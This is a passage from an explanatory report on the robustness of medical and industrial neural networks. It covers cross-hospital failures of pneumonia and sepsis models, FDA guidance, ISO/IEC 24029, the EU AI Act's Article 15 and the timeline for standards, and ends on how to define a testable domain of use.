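Zech and colleagues then tested whether this ability did harm. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 73.9 per cent on new images from those hospitals and 73.2 per cent on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 89.9 per cent on new images from the two hospitals but only 64.1 per cent on those from Indiana. Because the researchers changed the prevalence at each hospital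 themselves and held the overall rate constant, this is much better evidence about the cause than a simple comparison of hospitals.

The networks were not robust to a change of hospital, but the size of the loss is somewhat uncertain. Images from Mount Sinai were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This standard was looser than the one used elsewhere, so some of the losses may reflect a different definition of pneumonia. Networks trained at one hospital showed no statistically significant loss on the Indiana data, but those data contained only 39 cases, so the researchers could easily have missed a drop of several points.

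### A sepsis model with other faults

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour of delay in treating it is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic, which makes hospital record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a University of Michigan group led by Andrew Wong tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 63 per cent, whereas Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROC ranged from 47 to 83 per cent across several such tests.

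The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, so its failure is not direct evidence about neural networks. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name three likely causes. The model treated antibiotics as a warning sign, though doctors usually order them because they already suspect an infection. Its developers judged it against labels that were not based on clinical criteria. It also generalised poorly to other hospitals. Only the last is a lack of robustness. If Epic had tested the model at ten more hospitals against the same labels, it might well have found consistent performance even though the model was doing the wrong task.

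In 2022, Epic released a second version, built from decision trees, that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. AUROC ranged from 82 to 92 per cent, in line with Epic's own figures of 83 to 86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Performance held up here, but the study doesn't show how the model would have done without tuning.

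Even so, the sites needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients with sepsis. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis.

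The researchers also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores in that period. This removed 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis at Michigan. Counting them all as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody notices in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and specialists elsewhere examine the pictures. Google supplied clinics with a neural network that could examine the pictures immediately. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

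Their study was about how the system fitted into the nurses' work and did not measure diagnostic accuracy. The nurses submitted 1,838 photographs in the first six months, and the network rejected 21 per cent of them as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken to help patients' pupils open wide enough for a good picture. Slow internet connections caused further delays. Some patients whose photographs the system rejected had to travel to a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong.

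Whether this was a lack of robustness depends on which measure was supposed to stay the same. The network may have graded the photographs it accepted as well as before, but poor lighting certainly reduced the share of patients who left the clinic with a result. An earlier test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), could not have revealed this problem, because all of its 25,326 photographs from the Thai screening programme were good enough to grade.

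The FDA warns manufacturers about the same effect. It gives the example of two phone apps that detect a skin disease with the same network, one of which rejects more photographs as low quality. That app will probably appear more accurate, because some of the pictures it rejects are simply hard cases. The FDA therefore suggests reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating performance as if the network had got all of them wrong. A system that is 95 per cent accurate on the photographs it accepts but rejects 21 per cent would then score 75 per cent.

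A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had a better result. Its network gave results during routine screening at several sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Among 7,651 patients, it was 94.7 per cent accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. Because the study ran in working clinics, this figure is more informative than one from a collection of good photographs. However, retinal specialists also read every image as a safeguard, which a clinic relying on the network alone would not have.

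### Recent tests and recalls

A network can lose accuracy over time even at the hospital that supplied its training data. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays on two sets of patients from the same institution. AUROC was 76 per cent on new patients from the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 67 per cent on the second, which ran until January 2022. A hospital that tests a network before buying it may therefore need to test it again a year later.

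Public records often do not show whether an AI device has been tested at more than one hospital. In 2021 Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices and found no report of testing at more than one site for 93 of them. In 2025 Windecker and colleagues found that the summaries for just over half of 903 authorised devices reported any clinical performance study. Some manufacturers may have done tests that the summaries omit, but hospitals cannot use those results to compare products if they cannot see them.

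Recalls are also a rough sign of trouble. Lee and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common reason. A scanner that contains a network counts as an AI device even if the faulty part is not the network, so we cannot tell from these figures how many networks failed because conditions had changed. But the figures suggest that many faults are found only when hospitals start using the device.

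### What medical regulators ask for

The FDA deals with robustness most directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the coming twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed it in the second tier. Even the final version will not be binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because it describes what FDA reviewers expect to see.

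In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use, as far as the risk warrants. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. Manufacturers should also report performance separately by site, equipment type and patient group. For image networks, the FDA mentions shifted or rotated pictures, changes in light and random noise as possible sources of error, especially when an ordinary phone takes the pictures.

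The FDA's draft says that at least three US sites in different regions "may be appropriate" for a clinical test, and that manufacturers usually report 95 per cent confidence intervals. It does not set a minimum accuracy or a largest acceptable drop between sites. Manufacturers choose their own performance goal, justify it clinically and fix it before the test. The lower end of the result's confidence interval must then be above the goal. If the goal is to detect 85 per cent of cases, a network that detects 90 out of 100 does not meet it, because the interval extends down to about 83 per cent, but one that detects 360 out of 400 does, because the larger sample narrows the interval.

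The guidance leaves a gap in testing for robustness, because a test must include enough patients from a subgroup for a statistically firm result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A device could therefore pass with only a few dozen patients scanned on the type of machine that a particular hospital owns. That hospital should ask for both the test results and the number of patients behind each one.

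A network may need retraining when equipment or patients change, and US manufacturers would often need a new authorisation for the modified device. They can avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August to replace a version from December 2024. For example, a plan might cover retraining for a new model of scanner and include a test that the network still works on the old ones. The manufacturer proposes the pass mark for such tests, so here too there is no general number.

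Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their rules, has finalised a document on how to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In January 2025 the forum also published ten principles of good machine learning practice, based on a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators drew up in 2021. Several bear on robustness: test data should be independent of training data and represent the intended patients, tests should take place under clinically relevant conditions, and manufacturers should keep monitoring the device in use. The principles are broad and set no numerical requirements.

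Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to test in this way because nobody can list every question a doctor might ask it. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. The law firm Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains that the agency is considering an examination like those doctors take, which would include generalisability, followed by a trial in realistic clinical conditions. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. Some of the evidence of robustness would then arrive only after the device was in use with patients.

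The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software to be reliable and repeatable and to perform in line with its intended use, but its rules for software do not mention robustness by name. The AI Act explicitly requires robustness for high-risk devices, which are mainly those that need an assessment by an independent body. Joint guidance published in June 2025 by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board says that the two laws complement each other and that manufacturers can cover both in one set of technical documents. Neither law sets a numerical threshold for robustness. The guidance predates the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, so manufacturers should check any dates in it against the amended Act.

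### Should each hospital run its own test?

Some researchers think that a general demonstration of robustness matters less than a test at the hospital that will use the system. In a 2023 paper titled *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster and colleagues argue that performance varies with place and time, so success elsewhere is limited evidence of how a model will perform locally. In the same year, Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing external validation with repeated local tests. The second Epic model partly supports these views. It did well at all four health systems, but no certificate could have specified that Michigan should raise alerts at 14 and Emory at 37.

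Small hospitals cannot easily follow this advice. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients a year and 3.5 per cent of them, or 70, develop sepsis. If the model catches 42 of those cases, the hospital can conclude from a year of data only that the model's true sensitivity is probably between 48 and 71 per cent. Somebody also has to decide which patients really had sepsis. In a US survey that Nong and colleagues published in 2025, only 61 per cent of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to have done so.

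Local tests, however well funded, can also miss a network's reliance on clues specific to one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, with no errors on more than 6,000 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network that used the department as a clue to pneumonia would do well in a test at Mount Sinai, and the hospital might discover the problem only after buying new X-ray machines. A test at other hospitals is more likely to expose it.

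It therefore makes sense for suppliers to test their systems across many hospitals and types of equipment, and for each hospital to check what the supplier cannot know. Some of these checks are easy because they don't require confirmed diagnoses. A hospital can check that its scanner is on the list of tested models, and count how many alerts the system raises in a week or how many photographs it rejects. Choosing the score at which to raise an alert is harder because it requires confirmed cases.

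Small hospitals can test a model more thoroughly by working together. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each health system ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the researchers then compared the results without sharing any patient data. A group of small hospitals could do the same, although they would have to agree on a definition of sepsis and find someone to write the analysis. A hospital that cannot join such a group can look for published results from places with similar patients. For example, the second Epic model did best at the two health systems where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and a small hospital can check its own records to see whether the same is true of its cases.

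## What the standards and the law ask for

Suppliers who must produce evidence of robustness and buyers who must judge it can consult two sets of rules. The three-part ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and the EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems. Neither sets a figure that a network must reach, so the provider, the firm that develops the system and sells it under its own name, has to choose one before testing and defend the choice. A European standard could narrow that freedom, but the one for robustness became a separate project only in August 2026.

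### Who writes the standards and how much force they have

ISO and IEC share a technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes their standards on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to draft the texts and then vote on them. In Europe, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards, including those that support the AI Act.

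JTC 21 has adopted Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series unchanged, but it has developed its own standards on some central topics of the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the special features of the European context. The European work on robustness is part of the trustworthiness series.

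These committees produce technical reports and international standards. A technical report gives information about a subject but sets no requirements. An international standard usually does set requirements, which the drafters mark with "shall", while they mark recommendations with "should". Using a standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. If a foundry's contract requires an inspection system to follow ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, the supplier must meet every requirement marked "shall" in that standard.

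A harmonised standard is voluntary too, but a provider who follows it gains the presumption of conformity. The authorities then have to assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise. A provider who does not follow the standard can still comply with the law, but has to prove it by other means.

### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

Part 1 (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1), published in 2021, is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. CEN approved it in December 2023, which did not give it any greater force. Tamponi and colleagues wrongly call it a harmonised standard. It sets no requirements, and the Commission has not cited it in support of the AI Act. Advertising a network as "compliant with ISO/IEC TR 24029-1" therefore gives buyers no assurance, because the report contains nothing to comply with.

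Part 2, from 2023, is a full ISO/IEC standard on formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof. Because a proof needs an exact statement, the user must specify beforehand how the output should behave when the input changes, and decide how large a set of inputs to cover. For example, a supplier might prove that a network that inspects castings never changes its label when the brightness of a photograph varies by up to 2 per cent. Even if the proof is correct, whether 2 per cent is enough depends on the factory's lamps, so no general standard can settle it.

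Part 3 covers statistical methods. In June 2026 the ISO/IEC catalogue listed it as a draft on which members had finished voting. A draft can still change before publication and, according to its cover page, may not be referred to as an international standard. Anyone given a claim of compliance with Part 3 should therefore ask which version the supplier used.

Under the ISO/IEC draft (2025), the user must specify and document the robustness objectives and metrics at the outset, describe the domain of use, and state whether the claim concerns in-domain or out-of-distribution robustness. In testing, the user must examine perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. A supplier who has tested dim light and sensor noise one at a time may still have to test a noisy camera in dim light. The user must also compare the result in each part of the domain, such as noon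 or dusk, with the threshold for that part, so that a good result in one does not hide a failure in another.

These duties continue after delivery. The user must regularly collect data that represent the system's actual use and check them against the same thresholds, as often as the risk warrants. If the network keeps learning, the user must test it on both the earlier data distribution and the new one, which would show whether learning the new lamp made it forget the old one.

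The user, however, must set the threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. The draft lists what to consider (the task, the domain, the particular use, existing knowledge and good practice) but gives no figures and no procedure for deriving a threshold. If the measured drop is smaller than the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. Since the choice of threshold can decide whether a system counts as robust, a buyer should read the justification before the result.

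Suppliers can also delay setting a threshold until development, when the draft requires them to choose one in light of a baseline measurement of performance. By then the developers know roughly what their network can do, and will be tempted to choose a threshold that it will pass. The draft also lets them adjust the domain of use at this stage. A supplier who finds that a network fails below 200 lux may properly exclude such light from the domain and warn customers about it. But this change can also remove an awkward result from the test report, and a reader can discover that only by checking the earlier version of the documents.

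Leaving the threshold open makes sense because a five-point drop is trivial in a system that recommends films but may be intolerable in one that detects people near a press. The draft requires suppliers to show their reasoning, which helps buyers who know enough about the task to question it.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires only high-risk systems to be robust. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, covered by EU laws listed in the Act, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Others are used for sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding who gets a university place.

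Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout its life cycle. It must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its environment, particularly those caused by contact with people or other systems. Providers can achieve this partly through redundancy, such as backup systems and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, providers must also deal with feedback loops, in which its biased outputs become its training data.

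Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, adds "unexpected situations" to the list of things that a system should withstand. Recitals are not binding, but courts give them much weight when interpreting the articles. Recital 75 also recommends mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it encounters an anomaly or leaves its predetermined boundaries. For example, a casting inspection system that sends black pictures to a human has such a mechanism. A provider who relies on one needs evidence that it triggers when it should, and testing the network's accuracy does not provide that evidence.

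Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A hospital that wants to know whether a device works with its scanner can therefore start with the instructions.

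*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a close legal reading of Article 15, notes that "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" seem to set different levels, and argues that the second phrase specifies what the first means for robustness. Providers still don't have to maximise robustness at the expense of everything else, because the Act also requires them to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance its requirements against each other, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which need not be zero.

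If they are right, a provider may need to do more than meet its own threshold. Suppose it allows a drop of 5 points and measures a drop of 4. Under the draft of Part 3, that result is sufficient. Under the AI Act, an authority could still ask why the drop is 4 points when a well-known training method would have reduced it to 1. No court has had to decide this, because the duty does not apply yet, but a cautious provider will keep a record of the alternatives it tried and why it rejected them.

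Nolte and colleagues also find gaps that standards would have to fill. The Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider, and a network can look more robust under one metric than under another. It requires "consistent" performance without defining how much variation it allows, although some is unavoidable. It also regulates whole systems, whereas research on robustness often tests only the model inside. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider has to assess each component separately and then combine the results. That seems necessary but insufficient. If a network was tested only on clean pictures, it may fail on the noise that the camera's specification allows, even though both components passed their tests.

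### From the Commission's request to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, as much EU product law has done since 1985. The Commission starts the process by requesting standards, and in May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, in request M/593, to cover ten aspects of AI, including accuracy (item six) and robustness (item seven). JTC 21 evidently lacked people to write these two. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards work, published an appeal titled *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, in which the organisers were "urgently looking for experts" on both.

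JTC 21's experts draft each standard, and anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body during a public enquiry. The members of CEN and CENELEC then vote. An annex to each standard explains how the standard relates to the legislation, as in CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft on quality management. A provider should check this annex first, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

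The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its officials assess the finished standard and that, if they are satisfied, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

One AI standard has completed this route. In October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286:2026, which gives a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management rules (Article 17), as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. A provider who follows the standard can show that it manages quality as the Act requires, but this is no evidence that its networks are robust, which Article 15 requires separately.

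The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could support Article 17, and rejected it because its concept of risk and its objective differed from those of the Act. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 would probably run into difficulties too. Under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. A threshold that each user sets, even with a written justification, is hard to reconcile with the first requirement.

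The European drafters cannot sensibly set one threshold for every high-risk system, from a scanner to a credit model, but the Commission may see any choice they leave to the provider as arbitrary. They could prescribe how to derive the threshold, for example from the harm that each type of error causes, and let the figure vary. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act in February 2025, it identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems.

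If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which also create a presumption of conformity. When it replied to the Ombudsman, it had no plans to write any, but it was considering guidance to fill the gap until the standards are ready. Guidance may help a provider interpret Article 15, but it does not create the presumption.

Who checks conformity with the AI Act depends on the system. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment alone, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to see the robustness tests before the system goes on sale, although market surveillance authorities can ask for them later. Products such as medical devices go through the usual procedure for their sector. If that procedure involves a notified body (an independent assessor designated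 by a member state), the same body also checks the product against the Act's requirements.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those for face recognition. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and must otherwise go to a notified body. As long as there is no harmonised standard for robustness, they therefore need a notified body, whereas for providers of recruitment software the delay mainly reduces legal certainty.

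### The robustness standard and the new dates

The planned European standard on robustness has a new number, which the catalogues do not yet fully reflect. Robustness was to be covered together with accuracy in prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives May 2025 as the start of that draft. In Serbia, the comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an entry from the national standards institute, ISS. The committee then split the subject into Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness (prEN 18229-5). DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both.

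Part 2 is now a standard on transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as such. DIN still offers the new draft of Part 2 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes a document about transparency. Someone who orders it to prepare for the robustness requirement will probably get the wrong text. In August, DIN's entry for Part 5 listed a start date and a responsible working group but no draft.

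M/593 set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards. In June 2025 the European Commission replaced the request with an amended version and extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. All the requested standards except the one on quality management were then still in development.

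The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the recitals give two reasons for this, the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had first proposed to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. The legislators made the dates fixed, so Article 15 will begin to apply in December 2027 whether or not Part 5 is ready.

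Work on Part 5 began only sixteen months before the first of these dates. A European standard takes six years on average, according to Commission figures in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The comparison is a little unfair, since the committee had already worked on robustness as half of the old Part 2. Still, a provider would be unwise to wait. Testing now against the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 gives no presumption of conformity, but it produces documented objectives, thresholds and results, most of which are likely to be required in some form by any later standard.

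Under a transitional rule, a system that a provider places on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have their own deadline. Recruitment software that a company buys in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 15, while a competing product launched a month later must. Buyers who want the same evidence for the older product will have to ask for it in the contract.

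### Accidents and attacks

The AI Act and ISO/IEC differ on what counts as robustness. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Act covers accidental causes of failure under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. ISO/IEC count resistance to adversarial examples as robustness. The draft of Part 3 places it under in-domain robustness, along with the ability to handle rare words and poor microphones.

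Under the Act, the same image can therefore raise a question of robustness or of cybersecurity, depending on how it came about. If a network misreads a stop sign because mud has splashed on it, the failure concerns robustness, but if someone designed a sticker to cause the same error, it concerns cybersecurity. Someone who puts a band's sticker on the sign acts deliberately but isn't trying to exploit a weakness in the system, so that case probably concerns robustness too. The same change in training may well fix all three.

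The AI Act's line between robustness and cybersecurity is fairly new. The expert group's 2019 guidelines listed resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and a Commission white paper still put it under robustness and accuracy. The first draft of the AI Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 still reflects the older view, since it includes resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance in technical robustness. Nolte and colleagues point to a further conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which also counts accidental causes as cyberthreats. A certificate under that law can create a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, and it is unclear how accidental causes then fit into those requirements.

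The boundary may also affect how much a provider has to do. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks, and Nolte and colleagues read the requirement for attacks as slightly lower. They suggest this is because providers have more control over accidental causes. That explanation is only partly convincing, since providers don't control some of these causes, such as the weather or a hospital's choice of scanner.

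A provider who has followed the ISO/IEC draft may have one robustness report that covers two legal requirements, robustness and cybersecurity. The European standards will separate them again. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, lists among its subjects adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. It would be sensible to label every test by the cause it simulates, so that tests with random noise go into the robustness file and tests with deliberate noise into the cybersecurity file. The labels also help buyers, because a supplier who calls a network robust may be claiming that it resists attacks if they use the word as ISO/IEC do, but not if they use it in the Act's sense.

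### Are general standards too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues object that the AI Act and the planned standards are horizontal, meaning that they apply to every sector, whereas the perturbations that matter depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They argue that such broad standards have to stay abstract, which leaves providers to interpret them, perhaps in whatever way is most convenient. They doubt that Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 will solve this, and point out that it covers only neural networks, while the Act also covers other kinds of AI. They add that the Commission's request called for a range of technical options and, where appropriate, sector-specific specifications.

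As a remedy, they propose horizontal standards that would define the terms and shared principles, and standards for each domain that would identify its risks, map them to the stages of a system's life and guide the choice of methods. A growing repository would hold these, along with benchmarks and experience from regulatory sandboxes, in which providers try out systems under an authority's supervision. Providers could propose new methods and share what they had learned.

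The proposal would help a provider of medical scanners far more than another general text would. But it would take time, because CEN and CENELEC have struggled to produce one set of horizontal standards, and a set for each domain would need many more experts. A repository would be easier to keep up to date, but somebody would have to vet the methods in it, because the providers who contribute them have an interest in methods that make their own products look good. The repository also could not create a presumption of conformity by itself, because the Commission must first check and cite a particular text.

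The car industry already has something like the middle layer. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. ISO issues a PAS, or publicly available specification, when an industry needs guidance before a full standard could be ready. It must turn the PAS into a standard or withdraw it within six years. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun.

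Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers start from a hazard to the vehicle, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and work back to safety requirements for the AI component. They then collect data that cover the conditions in which the car will drive, test the component, and build an assurance argument, a structured case that links the evidence to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. The perturbations that matter are those that could cause the hazard, whereas the horizontal texts do not specify which ones matter. ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes no general failure rate and creates no presumption of conformity. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

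### Access to the texts and to the drafting

Standards bodies sell their texts. The 16-page draft of Part 3 costs 67 Swiss francs, and a user also needs three other ISO/IEC documents whose requirements it incorporates. The sum is small for a company, but Tamponi and colleagues think that copyright also hinders research, because people who cannot read the official definition of robustness use other definitions instead.

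In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in free access to the law justifies disclosing them. The campaign group Public.Resource.Org had brought the case. The Commission considers that the ruling applies only to standards that the Official Journal has cited, which include EN 18286 but not drafts such as prEN 18229-5.

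CEN and CENELEC (2025) accept that people should be able to read harmonised standards for free, but want to keep their copyright. Sales of the standards help pay for drafting, so free access without other funding could slow drafting further. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation that would provide free access through dedicated repositories and cut the average drafting time from six years to four. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open source software, as a step in the right direction.

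In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that nobody outside JTC 21 could find out who its members were, whose interests they represented or what they discussed, and that big technology companies dominated it. This matters for robustness because small choices in a standard can favour particular firms. For example, a company whose network copes well with noise but badly with dim light would gain if the standard emphasised noise, and the public could not see who had argued for that emphasis.

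The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that set their own rules, and that seven Commission officials followed the work of JTC 21 as observers. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the results are on a platform closed to outsiders, and the "independent" experts may include consultants with industrial clients, which is why the complaint asked that consultants name their clients. The Commission's better argument was that its own rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the providers of AI systems, who know most about how such systems fail. This supports letting providers take part, but it hardly justifies concealing who the experts work for.

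In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. The decision of 25 November found no maladministration, according to the case record for the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026). But Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For now, people outside the committee have their best chance to influence the robustness standard when the draft reaches public enquiry.

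### The voluntary approach in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and following it creates no presumption of conformity because it isn't tied to a general AI law. Organisations that use it should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far its performance generalises beyond the conditions in which they developed it. NIST deliberately lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Binding requirements come from contracts, state laws and sector regulators, such as the FDA for medical devices.

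American firms can use NIST's framework without waiting for a committee to finish a harmonised standard, but they have no assurance that an authority will accept their work. NIST discusses adversarial examples under security, so it divides the subject more as the AI Act does than as ISO/IEC does. An American provider that sells a high-risk system in the EU must still meet Article 15, but it can reuse its tests as evidence if they cover the conditions in which Europeans will use the system.

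## Writing a robustness claim that can be tested

Suppose a company advertises its neural network for inspecting castings as "robust to poor lighting". Nobody can test this claim, because it does not specify how dim the light may get or how much worse the network may then perform. Someone has to set both limits before testing starts, and this step involves most of the choices in a robustness assessment.

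### The six steps of an assessment

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the overview that opens the 24029 series, divides the work into six steps:

1. State the robustness goals, the metrics and the criteria for the final decision. Other stakeholders, such as the buyer, may have to approve them.
2. Plan the tests and write a protocol that covers the set-up, the data, the unusual cases and the analysis.
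3. Conduct the tests in the real world, in simulation or in both.
4. Analyse the outcome with the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret the results, for instance by asking whether dim light caused a drop or whether the dim photographs happened to show smaller cracks.
6. Decide whether the network has met the goals. If it has not, return to whichever earlier step needs correcting.

When the team returns to an earlier step, it can change the goals or the metrics. It may have a good reason, for example that the first metric didn't account for false alarms. But a team could also drop a metric because the network did badly on it, so the team should record every round in the protocol.

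ISO/IEC's example of a goal that is too vague is that a network should be robust to inputs unlike its training data. A network might handle some unfamiliar inputs perfectly and fail completely on others. Their improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and may be physically possible or hypothetical, and it refers to a list of metrics. This is still too vague to test, because the tester has to choose the metric, the change in the inputs and the acceptable drop in performance.

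### Describing the domain of use

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), the standard on formal methods, requires users to describe the domain of use by clearly defined attributes, and recommends giving each attribute bounds. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might include a face at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70 per cent of it visible. The domain of the casting inspector might look like this:

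| Attribute | Bounds |
|---|---|
| Castings | Pump housings of models A and B, dry and free of oil |
| Defects | Cracks and pores at least 1 mm long, measured under a microscope |
| Light at the casting | 300 to 700 lux, usually 600 |
| Position | 40 to 45 cm from the camera, turned by up to 10 degrees |
| Camera | One named model with a fixed exposure time |

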